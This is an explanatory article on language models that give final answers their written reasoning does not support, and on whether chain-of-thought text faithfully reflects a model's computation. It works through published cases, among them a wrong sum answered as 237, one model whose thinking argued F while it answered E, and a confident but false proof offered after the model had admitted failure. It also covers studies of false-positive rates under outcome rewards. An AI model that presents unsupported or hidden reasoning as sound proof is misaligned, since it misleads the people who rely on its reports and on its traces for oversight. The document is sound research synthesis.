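# Unsupported final answers in language model reasoning, and whether the written reasoning reflects the computation

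## What is an unsupported final answer, and what would it mean for written reasoning to be faithful?

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering a problem, and sometimes the final answer is unsupported, meaning that it does not follow from that reasoning. The derivation may contradict itself, stall, or reduce to a trivial identity such as I = I, and then the next line gives a definite value. That value may be wrong, or it may be correct, either by luck or because the model drew on something that the text does not show.

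This matters because many researchers read the written reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers about written reasoning. They estimate that 217 of them base a method or a safety argument on treating the text as an account of the model's internal computation.

### How a model gets from a question to an answer

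A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol. At each step, the network takes in the question and its own output so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

A model's chain of thought, or trace, is the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13, then adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30. Writing down the 13 helps because the model can use it in every later prediction.

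Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it sampled 16 outputs for each question. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program rewarded the output if that answer matched the reference answer. A second reward of equal weight depended only on format, which required the reasoning to be between designated tags. Each output's score was its total reward minus the average for the 16 outputs, divided by their standard deviation, and training made high-scoring outputs more likely.

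Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs reach the right answer and all 16 keep to the format. If a match counts as 1 and a miss as 0, the four correct outputs score about +1.7 each and the other twelve about −0.6. Each correct output gets +1.7 whether its derivation is sound or goes wrong halfway. A training signal that depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference is called an outcome reward. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained, hypothesizing that human-defined patterns might limit what the model could discover, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

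The network produces the final answer in the same loop as the text before it, by computing one more set of probabilities. *CASE* (2026), a paper on making written reasoning more faithful, writes this step as p(y | z, x), the probability of answer y given both the instruction z and the reasoning x. After "5 + 12 + 13 =", a competent model will put nearly all the probability on 30. But the reasoning influences the answer without forcing it, and no part of the program checks that the answer follows from the reasoning. The question is still in the input, so the network can work out an answer directly from it, or recall one from training, and output that instead.

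### Correct, supported, faithful

Correctness, support and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Comparing an answer with the reference shows whether it is correct. An answer is supported if it follows from the written steps, whether or not those steps are true, and a careful reader can usually tell. A written trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is harder to judge because it depends on what happened in the network, which a reader often cannot establish from the text alone.

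An answer can be correct without being supported by the written reasoning, or supported without being correct. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the problem of how many legs three spiders have, which is simple enough to illustrate all four combinations of correct or incorrect and supported or unsupported.

| | The text supports the answer | The text does not support the answer |
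| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer correct | 3 × 8 = 24, so 24 | 3 × 8 = 22, so 24 |
| Answer wrong | 3 × 8 = 22, so 22 | 3 × 8 = 24, so 26 |

The answer in "3 × 8 = 22, so 22" is supported because it follows from the written line, even though the multiplication is false. Support is therefore a weaker requirement than proof. A supported answer can also be correct when the reasoning is unsound, as in "a spider has 6 legs, 3 × 6 = 24, so 24", where two errors cancel. Grading by the final answer alone would pass both that solution and "3 × 8 = 22, so 24". Both are false positives, which are solutions marked correct despite unsound reasoning.

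The literature does not distinguish "unsupported" from "unfaithful." In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) label a response "unfaithful" when its final answer is correct but the derivation does not justify it. Their average rate of 7.2% across 39 models is therefore the share of correct answers that are unsupported. Yee and colleagues likewise call reasoning text faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion, and neither test involves examining the network's internal computation.

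### How a derivation ends without support

An unsupported final answer is easiest to see when the reasoning ends in a tautology. For example, if I is the integral of x sin x from 0 to π, substituting π − x for x gives I = 2π − I, so I = π. Making the same substitution again undoes the first and leaves I = I, which is true of every number. A model that reaches I = I and then writes "therefore I = π" has given the correct value, but its written steps don't support π over any other number.

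*PRMBench* (2025), a test for tools that check reasoning step by step, writes circular logic as S → A → B → S, a loop that returns to its starting statement. Some loops are harmless. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) gives an example in which X is 5, doubling gives 10, and halving returns 5, "confirming" that X is 5. An earlier step had already established that X is 5, so the loop only adds an unnecessary line. A loop is harmful when the reasoning uses the conclusion it is meant to establish as a premise. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which covers advanced proofs, reserves the term "circular reasoning" for that case.

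In other cases, a value appears without a derivation. Liu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the central charge c of a certain quantum field theory, which depends on a parameter λ. The model's last worked expression reduces to c/2 = 1, so c would be 2 whatever λ is. The model then mentions "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gives the correct result, c/2 = −6λ² + 6λ − 1, but the response contains no sign tracking that would turn the first expression into the second. *AdvancedMathBench* lists a related but milder error, the unjustified logical leap, in which "clearly" or "it follows" replaces an argument.

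A value can also contradict what the model has just derived. (The central charge does this too, so the categories overlap.) In another case from Liu and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick had to find the determinant of a two-by-two matrix. It derived one entry as 28h² + 8h, then claimed to have simplified this to 4h(2h + 1), which is actually 8h² + 4h, and put that in the matrix. The inserted entry happens to be correct, so the determinant was correct too. The unsupported step is in the middle of the derivation, and the steps from matrix to determinant are valid, so someone who checked only the final lines would miss the problem.

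A model may also declare a result after its attempts to derive it have failed. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how to grade university-level proofs, describes models that wrote long stretches of algebra to prove a hard combinatorial identity. When the algebra broke down or went in circles, they stated the identity as an established fact. A human expert gave one of these proofs, by OpenAI's o3-deep-research, a score of zero, noting that the model "eventually just assumes what is to be proved". The last line of such a proof comes from the question, which states the conclusion to be proved. A model can't copy its answer this way when a problem asks for a number.

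A terminal guess is an unsupported answer that comes after the derivation has visibly failed or stalled. The term describes only the text, so the model may have recalled the value, computed it without writing the computation down, or picked something plausible.

### Two definitions of faithfulness

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, define faithfulness precisely enough to measure, at the price of working with a toy problem. They train small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on chains of the form e₁ → e₂ → e₃: a prompt, one reasoning step, a solution. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. One correct chain is

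2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The correct rule f₁ leads from the prompt to the step, and the correct rule f₂ leads from the step to the solution. The trained model has its own versions of both, which may be faulty. Its version of the second, f̂₂(e₁, e₂), takes both the prompt e₁ and the step e₂ as inputs, because the prompt is still in the model's context when it predicts the solution.

The observational definition compares the written chain with the correct one. Reasoning is faithful if both the step and the solution match for every prompt, so even a wrong step that leads to a wrong answer counts as unfaithful. Wang and colleagues point out two weaknesses. First, correct chains are a tiny fraction of all possible chains, and the comparison doesn't establish what the model does on the rest. Second, a matching chain could be step-by-step work or an explanation attached to an answer the model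 reached another way. A model trained only on correct chains could learn to compute the solution from the step, from the prompt, or from a mixture of the two, and any of these would fit the training data perfectly and pass the test.

The causal definition asks what happens to the answer when someone changes the step. Wang and colleagues define two extremes:

- stepwise reasoning: f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂) for every prompt and every step
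- skip-step reasoning: f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(f₁(e₁)) for every prompt and every step

If the 18 in the chain above is replaced with 50, a stepwise model answers 31, since 50 − 19 = 31. A skip-step model still answers 96, because it computes its answer from the prompt alone. Trained models can fall between these extremes, so one of the paper's measures is the share of prompts on which the most likely answer stays the same after a random replacement of this kind.

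The paper calls reasoning "perfectly faithful" only if it is stepwise and its first step is correct, which makes the causal definition strictly stronger than the observational one. Without the requirement of a correct first step, a flawed trace can be faithful. If a stepwise model writes 2 × 9 − 19 → 17 − 19 → 95, the step and the answer are both wrong, but the trace still shows where the 95 came from, because changing the 17 would change the answer. If a skip-step model writes 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, every symbol is correct, but the trace is unfaithful because the model didn't use 18 − 19 to produce 96.

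If faithfulness means reflecting the computation, the looser reading, which doesn't require the reasoning to be sound, fits better. Barez and colleagues also favor this reading. They list four criteria: the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They then relax the last one, since a model can reason incorrectly and a faithful record would show that.

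Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed model, gave a good explanation of its arithmetic that did not match its computation. Interpretability researchers traced how it adds 36 and 59, and found a kind of lookup table for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60" working alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as a school textbook would. It gave this explanation on request, after answering, so the case is closely related to an unfaithful chain of thought but not quite an instance of one.

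The spider problem shows how an unsupported final answer can reveal that the written reasoning is incomplete. Yee and colleagues planted the false product 3 × 8 = 22 in a trace and let the model continue. The model could carry the error through to 22, which gives no sign of a gap between text and computation. It could also write "Oops, I made a mistake!", redo the product and end on 24, so that the correction appears in the text. Or it could go straight from 22 legs to a final answer of 24. In that case the written steps lead to 22, so the 24 came from something outside them, and the text is an incomplete record of the computation at that point. But a supported answer doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, because a skip-step model can write a fully supported answer every time.

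In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) divide the causal idea further. They hold that information should flow from the prompt P to the answer A only through the chain of thought C. This requires sufficiency (knowing C leaves little uncertainty about A), completeness (once C is known, P adds almost nothing about A) and necessity (changing C changes A). A trace can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Sufficiency is looser than support, since someone who reads "3 × 8 = 22" can predict a final answer of 24 quite well by redoing the multiplication, even though the written step doesn't support it. Jia and colleagues stress that necessity cannot be determined from a transcript alone, and testing it requires experiments that alter the trace and check whether the answer changes.

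Whether an answer is correct is a poor guide to whether the written reasoning supports it or reflects the model's computation. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label traces from four models on questions of logic, fact, mathematics and biology. The experts judged the traces unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers and faithful for 189 of 393 wrong ones. They saw only the text, and the sign of unfaithfulness they recorded most often was a skipped step, so their labels probably reflect whether the text supports the answer as much as whether it matches the computation. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) instead measures how much a model's predictions depend on steps that should not affect them, and it found no consistently clear link between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right.

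## What do recorded cases look like, line by line?

A few published cases of unsupported answers are detailed enough for a reader to redo the work by hand. The reader can find the last line that follows from the ones before it, then compare what the text supports at that point with what the model answered.

### An addition that comes out as 237

The clearest case is in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a long report by the model's developer, Anthropic, on how it tested the model. In this case, the model attempts a problem from the AIME competition. Let A be the set of positive divisors of 2025, and pick a subset of A at random. The probability that the subset is nonempty and that the least common multiple of its elements is 2025 equals m/n in lowest terms. The problem asks for m + n.

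Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, and A has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. The least common multiple is 2025 exactly when the subset contains at least one multiple of 3⁴ and at least one multiple of 5². Of the 15 divisors, 12 are not multiples of 3⁴, 10 are not multiples of 5², and 8 are multiples of neither. To count the qualifying subsets, start with all of them, subtract the 2¹² with no multiple of 3⁴ and the 2¹⁰ with no multiple of 5², and add back the 2⁸ with neither, which the subtraction removed twice:

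32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904

The probability is 27,904/32,768. Dividing top and bottom by 256 gives 109/128, so the answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

The model used the same method. Its separate thinking section contains only the factorization of 2025, and the rest of the work is in the response a user would see.

| What the model wrote | Check |
| --- | --- |
| 15 divisors, 2¹⁵ subsets | Correct |
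| 2¹⁰ subsets lack 3⁴, 2¹² lack 5² | Swapped, but harmless because it subtracts both |
| 32768 − 1024 − 4096 + 256 = 27904 | Correct |
| Subtract the empty set: 27903 | Wrong, because the count already excludes it |
| 27903 and 32768 are coprime | Correct for these numbers |
| 27903 + 32768 = 237 | False, because the sum is 60,671 |

The mistake is the extra subtraction. The empty set has no multiple of 3⁴ and no multiple of 5², so the formula counts it once, removes it twice and adds it back once, for a total of zero. Subtracting 1 more changes the answer a great deal, because the denominator is a power of 2. The numerator 27,904 shares a factor of 256 with it, but 27,903 is odd, so the fraction no longer simplifies.

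The reasoning becomes unsound at that subtraction, but each later step follows from the earlier ones until the final equals sign. The last sum equals 60,671, which would have been a wrong answer but fully supported by the written steps. The model instead wrote the correct answer to the original problem, which the sum does not equal.

An addition error is a poor explanation, since 237 is smaller than either of the numbers added. To get 237 from 27903/32768, the model would have had to add the missing 1 to the numerator, cancel 256 and then add the numerator and denominator, and none of these steps are in the text. Blind guessing is also unlikely, because AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999 and a random guess would be right about once in a thousand tries. A model familiar with the competition could have known from that range that 60,671 was wrong, but not that the answer was 237. The text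 alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the answer, as Anthropic suspects, or worked it out again without writing down the steps.

Other gaps are small enough for a reader to fill. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a paper on language model training, includes a school problem about Jo, who is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model finds that 120 pages remain. It then computes her progress in the last hour as 60 − 90 = −30 pages, divides 120 by 30 and correctly answers 4 hours. Dividing by −30 would have given −4, but the model had only subtracted in the wrong order, and dropping the minus sign fixes that. In the AIME case, no such small fix to the last line gives 237.

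### An integral that comes back to itself

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a short passage in which the model tries to evaluate an integral, I, and reaches this equation:

I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4)

Multiplying out the bracket gives 4 × π²/12 = π²/3 and 4 × I/4 = I. The first is subtracted and the second added, so

I = π²/3 − π²/3 + I

I = I

The algebra is correct, but the result is a tautology. The model writes "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!", which implies that at least one earlier attempt ended the same way.

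Both equations have the form I = a + bI, where a and b are known numbers. If b is anything other than 1, there is exactly one solution, I = a/(1 − b). The useful substitution for the integral of x sin x gave I = 2π − I, so a = 2π, b = −1 and I = π. In the Opus 4.6 equation, b is 1, so subtracting I from both sides leaves 0 = a. Since a is π²/3 − π²/3, this reduces to 0 = 0, which is true for every value of I. If the two π² terms had differed, the result would have been a contradiction, revealing a mistake in the working.

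Anthropic did not print the steps that led to the bracket, but the form of the equation suggests how the loop arose. Suppose the model had related I to a second quantity, J, by I = π²/3 − 4J. Solving for J gives J = π²/12 − I/4, which is the expression in the bracket. Substituting this back into the first equation uses the same relation twice. One equation in two unknowns can't determine either of them, so the model would have needed a second, independent relation between I and J.

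The model's explanation is that the integral is "so symmetric that every approach leads back to itself." That describes its attempts, but a convergent integral still has a definite value. Reaching a tautology shows only that these equations don't determine that value.

None of the printed lines is false, so the derivation has no incorrect step, but the lines never support a value. The published passage stops before any final answer, so it doesn't show whether the model guessed, found another method or admitted that it was stuck. Anthropic published it in a discussion of model welfare because an internal feature associated with frustration was active at the time.

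### A functional equation checked at one number

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use the term Miracle Step for a sudden jump to a correct expression with no valid derivation before it. Their main example, from a model they don't name, asks for all pairs of functions f and g from the positive integers to the positive integers such that, for every n,

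F + G = f(n + 1) − g(n + 1) + 1

Here F is the result of starting from n and applying f a total of g(n) + 1 times, and G is the result of starting from n and applying g a total of f(n) times. The model writes repeated application as an exponent, so f²(n) means f(f(n)), not the square of f(n). The only solution is f(n) = n, g(n) = 1. This pair works because applying f any number of times leaves n unchanged and g always returns 1, so the left side is n + 1. The right side is (n + 1) − 1 + 1, which is also n + 1. The hard part is proving that no other pair works.

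The model tries simple functions and tests each pair at n = 1:

- f(n) = n and g(n) = n give 2 = 1, so it rejects them.
- f(n) = n + 1 and g(n) = n give 4 = 2, so it rejects them.
- f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 give 2 = 2, so it declares them a solution.

The two rejections are valid, because a solution has to work for every n and a single failure rules it out. The acceptance isn't valid, because functions that pass at n = 1 can fail at other values. For example, f(n) = n² and g(n) = 2 make both sides equal 3 at n = 1, but at n = 2 the left side is 258 and the right side is 8.

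Mang and colleagues place the Miracle Step where the third pair appears, because no earlier step leads to it. But guessing a solution is legitimate if an adequate check follows. If the pair is treated as a guess, the first unsupported step comes slightly later, when the model concludes from n = 1 alone that the pair is a solution.

The model then tries to show that there are no others. It supposes that another solution exists, sets g(n) = 1 and correctly obtains f²(n) + 1 = f(n + 1). But next it sets f(n) = n, which brings back the pair it has already accepted, so it never examines a competitor. It also misreads f²(n) as n² and gets

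n² + 1 = n + 1

The model writes that this is not true for all n, then gives f(n) = n, g(n) = 1 as the only solution.

Mang and colleagues describe the misreading as an error that does not affect the final answer. They are right about that, but the error does affect whether the written reasoning supports the answer. Among positive integers, n² + 1 = n + 1 holds only for n = 1. If the model's calculation were correct, the last check before the answer would therefore show that the chosen pair fails.

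The argument that the answer came from outside the text is weaker here than in the AIME case. The identity function and the constant 1 are among the simplest functions, so someone trying simple pairs until one passed at n = 1 could easily arrive at them. The trace might therefore be a fairly faithful record of a bad method. But the model might instead have remembered the answer and added the failed attempts around it, and the text would be the same.

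Another case in the same paper has a similar shape. Claude Sonnet 4 had to count the pairs of positive real numbers (a, b) satisfying

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab

The model found the right pair by trial, reported some other attempts that failed, and asserted that there was only one solution. A few failed trials can't establish that, because there are infinitely many pairs to exclude, but a short argument can. For positive x and y, x + y is at least 2√(xy), with equality only when x = y. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is always at least 32ab. Equality requires 2a = 1, b = 1 and 2a = b, so the only solution is a = 1/2, b = 1.

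A correct answer can also follow from bad steps by coincidence. In another problem that Mang and colleagues print, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the model must find where it started. The model works backwards, but counts each of the three operations as a whole round, so its six steps undo only two rounds. It ends at (−7, −1), which is correct because two rounds always return a point to its starting position. The mistake is serious, but the answer follows entirely from what the model wrote, so it is supported in the sense used here.

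### Other endings recorded in 2025 and 2026

No published transcript seems to show both halves of the pattern, a tautology followed by a stated value. The nearest is probably the central-charge calculation that Liu and colleagues recorded from Claude Opus 4.6, in which the parameter λ drops out of the last worked expression. The reason is that the expression is a square in disguise:

λ² + (λ − 1)² − 2λ(λ − 1) = (λ − (λ − 1))² = 1

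This makes c equal to 2. The resemblance to I = I is limited, because I = I allows every value and c = 2 allows only one. The model then stated a formula equivalent to the correct one, c = 1 − 3(2λ − 1)². A square is never negative, so this formula gives at most 1 for real λ, and the answer disagrees with the calculation for every real λ.

A correct derivation can also end in a wrong final answer. Liu and colleagues asked Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for a conserved charge in a gauge theory, in terms of two given quantities, Q and g. The model derived Q/e + θeg/8π², which is the reference answer. It then multiplied the whole expression by e, to match the usual definition of electric charge, and boxed Q + θe²g/8π². This last step was unjustified because the problem had already fixed the normalization. But the model wrote down the step and the reason for it, so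 a reader can see how the boxed answer arose.

A transcript from the training of Claude Opus 4.5 contains no such reason for the change. A partially trained version of the model was working on an ambiguous visual question with lettered options. In its thinking, it kept insisting that the answer was F but then writing "FINAL ANSWER: E". Eventually it said it believed the answer was E, which was the expected one, and briefly explained why. The response to the user gave a similar explanation. Someone who read only the response would have seen reasons for E and no sign that the model had just argued for F. Anthropic reports a similar struggle between the answers 24 and 48 in the training of Opus 4.6.

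In a proof, the unsupported ending can be a whole argument. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes the model's attempt to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved as stated. The model soon noticed that the problem was underspecified but still attempted a genuine proof. It announced that it was giving up, kept going, and then settled on a trivial special case in which it set the free variables to zero. After returning to this approach 56 times, it confidently presented a final proof, which was incorrect. The system card doesn't include the proof, so a reader can't locate the faulty line, but it does show that the model repeatedly failed and acknowledged failure before its confident ending.

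### Breaks that the numbers do not show

A visible problem, such as a false sum or an abandoned approach, revealed all of these cases. A derivation can also fail when every number in it is correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies computer-generated school problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. In one problem, every salt marsh has 21 manatees, and every manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the number of organs per manatee is 21 + 18 = 39, which reduces to 16.

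A trace could add the number of manatees to the number of ilea by mistake. It would still contain 21 + 18 and get 16, and every later number would be right. The checking program would reject the step because the 21 came from the wrong quantity. A person reading quickly, or checking only the arithmetic, would probably accept it.

Finding the line where support ends doesn't show what the network computed. Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally. In one experiment, they trained a small model on problems paired with correct final answers but with written solutions to other, unrelated problems. The model never wrote a valid trace, since its steps named quantities from the wrong problem, but it correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations.

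## How often do models reach answers their reasoning does not support?

No published study seems to have counted terminal guesses directly. Researchers usually take solutions with correct final answers and count how many contain unsound reasoning, which gives a rate of false positives. These false positives only partly overlap with unsupported answers, because they include correct answers that follow from faulty steps and exclude all wrong answers.

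### Six kinds of false positive

Mang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with an outcome reward, then sampled four solutions from it for each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks. Four PhD students read the solutions, dropped five questions they couldn't judge, and sorted the false positives into six kinds.

| Kind | Cases | Example | Does the answer follow from the written steps? |
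| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 | Yes, if x isn't 0 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | Yes |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | No |
| Miracle Steps | 21 | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73 | No |
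| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true | Yes, if the assumption holds |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | Yes |

Under the earlier definition of support, applied in the last column, only 42 of the 131 cases are clearly unsupported, and half of those are Miracle Steps. A Miracle Step isn't always a terminal guess, because the jump can come in the middle of a solution and lead to valid work.

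In a separate comparison with an automatic grader, the annotators rejected 152 of this model's 403 right answers, or 38%. The 21 Miracle Steps would be about 5% of the 403, but this share is approximate because it combines figures from the comparison and the taxonomy, and the 152 doesn't match the taxonomy's 131.

The rate depended heavily on the questions. For this model and a second version that Mang and colleagues trained differently, the annotators rejected 14% of right answers on MATH500, a set of mostly routine competition exercises, compared with 41% on AIME 2024 and 53% on OlympiadBench, which has harder problems.

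Repeated sampling makes the problem worse. Pass@N, a common measure, is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts gives the right answer. Mang and colleagues compared it with a verified version that also requires sound reasoning, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts, the tested model's verified rate was 26.7%, and its ordinary Pass@N was 31.2 points higher, at about 58%. A program that picked a random integer from 0 to 999 for each attempt would have a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%, of hitting the answer at least once, so with this many attempts Pass@N provides very little evidence about reasoning. The verified rate is also approximate, since Gemini rejected 41 of the 251 solutions by the tested model that the annotators considered sound.

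### Problems that are easier to answer than to solve

Mang and colleagues compiled 32 questions to see whether stronger models had the same weakness. Each model answered each question once, and people checked the solutions.

| Model | False positives / right answers | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 4 / 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 / 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 11 / 26 | 42% |
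| o4-mini | 12 / 25 | 48% |

These rates are probably much higher than the same models would show on ordinary questions, because of how the questions were chosen. A question was included only if the small Qwen model had answered it correctly at least once in 32 attempts and the reasoning behind every correct answer was unsound. This selects for questions whose answers are easier to reach than to justify. If one question in ten were like this, and GPT-5 reasoned soundly on all the others, its 14% rate on the selected set would be about 1.4% overall.

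The samples are also small. With 4 failures in 29, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from roughly 5% to 31%. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high because the model often wrote so little that the annotators found its solutions hard to assess.

Some of the failures are fairly minor. On the equation (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab, GPT-5 ignored a case in which a denominator could be zero. On a geometry question about two rectangles, every model overlooked the different orders in which four points could lie on a line. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 made a more serious error on a question about the 2023rd row of a triangular array. They noticed that a function had the same value at 21 as at 1 and declared it periodic without proof.

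Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found an even larger gap without choosing problems likely to show one. They sampled 146 competition problems that ask for an answer and collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both reasoning models trained with outcome rewards. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning against official solutions in three rounds, each with a different expert. Of the 146 answers, 117 were right, but only 58 of those (49.6%) had sound reasoning.

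The rate again varied with the source. Reasoning was sound for 28 of 52 right answers on problems from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, and for 30 of 52 on problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public training dataset. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the models got 13 of 31 answers right, and none of the 13 had sound reasoning. IMO problems that ask for an answer often have a simple one that can be guessed from small cases, and most of the difficulty is in proving it. But with only 13 right answers, a true rate of sound reasoning as high as 20% could still produce none.

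Guo and colleagues used a strict standard. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, so one bad step was enough to fail it. They labeled 34.1% of all flawed solutions as guesses and 59.8% as logical fallacies, a broad category for errors that didn't fit elsewhere. Guesses are the closest to unsupported answers, but the 34.1% can't simply be applied to the 59 flawed solutions with right answers, because it also covers wrong answers and proofs. (The paper's introduction also says that 57.7% of sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws. In its results table, 57.7% is the share of right answers on those problems with sound reasoning, so the introduction may have the figure backwards.)

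All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. Their rates are best read as history.

### Speculation written up as proof

When a model jumps to an answer, its written reasoning may disclose the jump or present the result as proved. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026; first version 2025) studied the second case in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They call it an unfaithful illogical shortcut, meaning a clearly invalid, unacknowledged step that helps the model reach its answer.

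One of their examples comes from the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The problem asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which makes the left side 14, and found no integer c that fits. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there are no solutions for n ≥ 2. That answer is correct, but the written reasoning supports it with only one failed trial.

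A real proof is short. For n = 2, looking at remainders after division by 3 shows that a, b and c must all be multiples of 3. For n ≥ 3, a similar argument shows that all three must be even. Either way, dividing them by the common factor gives a smaller solution of the same equation, and this can't go on forever with positive integers. The model's solution has the phrase about careful examination instead of this argument, and a reader who skims it could easily believe that the model had proved the claim.

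Qwen 72B did something similar on a 1963 problem that asks for which integer a the polynomial x² − x + a divides x¹³ + x + 90. It proposed a = 2 and needed to check that the roots of x² − x + 2 are also roots of the larger polynomial. It wrote that they are roots of unity, which would put them at distance 1 from zero in the complex plane, but their distance is √2. It then wrote that "after testing and verifying" a = 2 works, which is again the right answer, but the text contains no test.

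To find such cases systematically, Arcuschin and colleagues started with 326 Putnam problems and kept 215 whose answers are hard to guess, leaving out yes/no questions, for example. They then used language models in three stages:

1. Keep only solutions with the right final answer, so that most ordinary mistakes drop out.
2. Identify the critical steps, meaning those on which the written argument for the answer depends.
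3. Ask eight yes/no questions about each step, such as whether it makes an obviously invalid deduction, whether the model later retracts it, and whether the remaining steps would be enough without it.

If all eight answers fitted the pattern of a shortcut, a person reviewed the case.

| Model | Right answers (of 215) | With a confirmed shortcut | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
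| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 24.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |

The paper gives 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ, but it seems to have divided each count by the other model's total. The table uses each model's own total, which makes the difference much larger. For all three developers, the reasoning model had the lower rate. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. Their requirements are demanding, since they exclude any gap that is subtle or that the model could have avoided with other steps it wrote.

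They also asked the models, in separate conversations, to judge their own solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its solutions with confirmed shortcuts, but also in 40 of its other 56 solutions, so this is weak evidence that it could recognize the errors it was making. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) run a cleaner test, in which models write proofs in a simple formal language and a program checks every step. The models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own.

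In research mathematics, the unsupported claim can come early in an argument. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The problems came from First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research whose answers had never been public. None of the proofs was correct, and each relied on at least one important claim with no justification, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call premise smuggling.

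One question asks whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, meaning they assign probability zero to the same events. They aren't, but Gemini answered in all three attempts that they are. In one attempt, it began by stating that the first measure is equivalent to a simpler, well-known one, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". That claim is false in three dimensions, the case in question, but the rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

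This answer counts as supported under the definition used so far, which doesn't require true premises, but the model has guessed a premise instead of the conclusion. Checking citations wouldn't catch this because there are none to check, and the audit confirmed no invented references in any of the eight proofs. In four of them, the model applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions don't hold, without a phrase such as "standard result" to introduce the unjustified claim.

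The eight-out-of-eight result is not a general rate, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was an older, mid-tier model, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose three questions on which First Proof's reports had already described invented citations or premises introduced without justification.

### Rates for newer models

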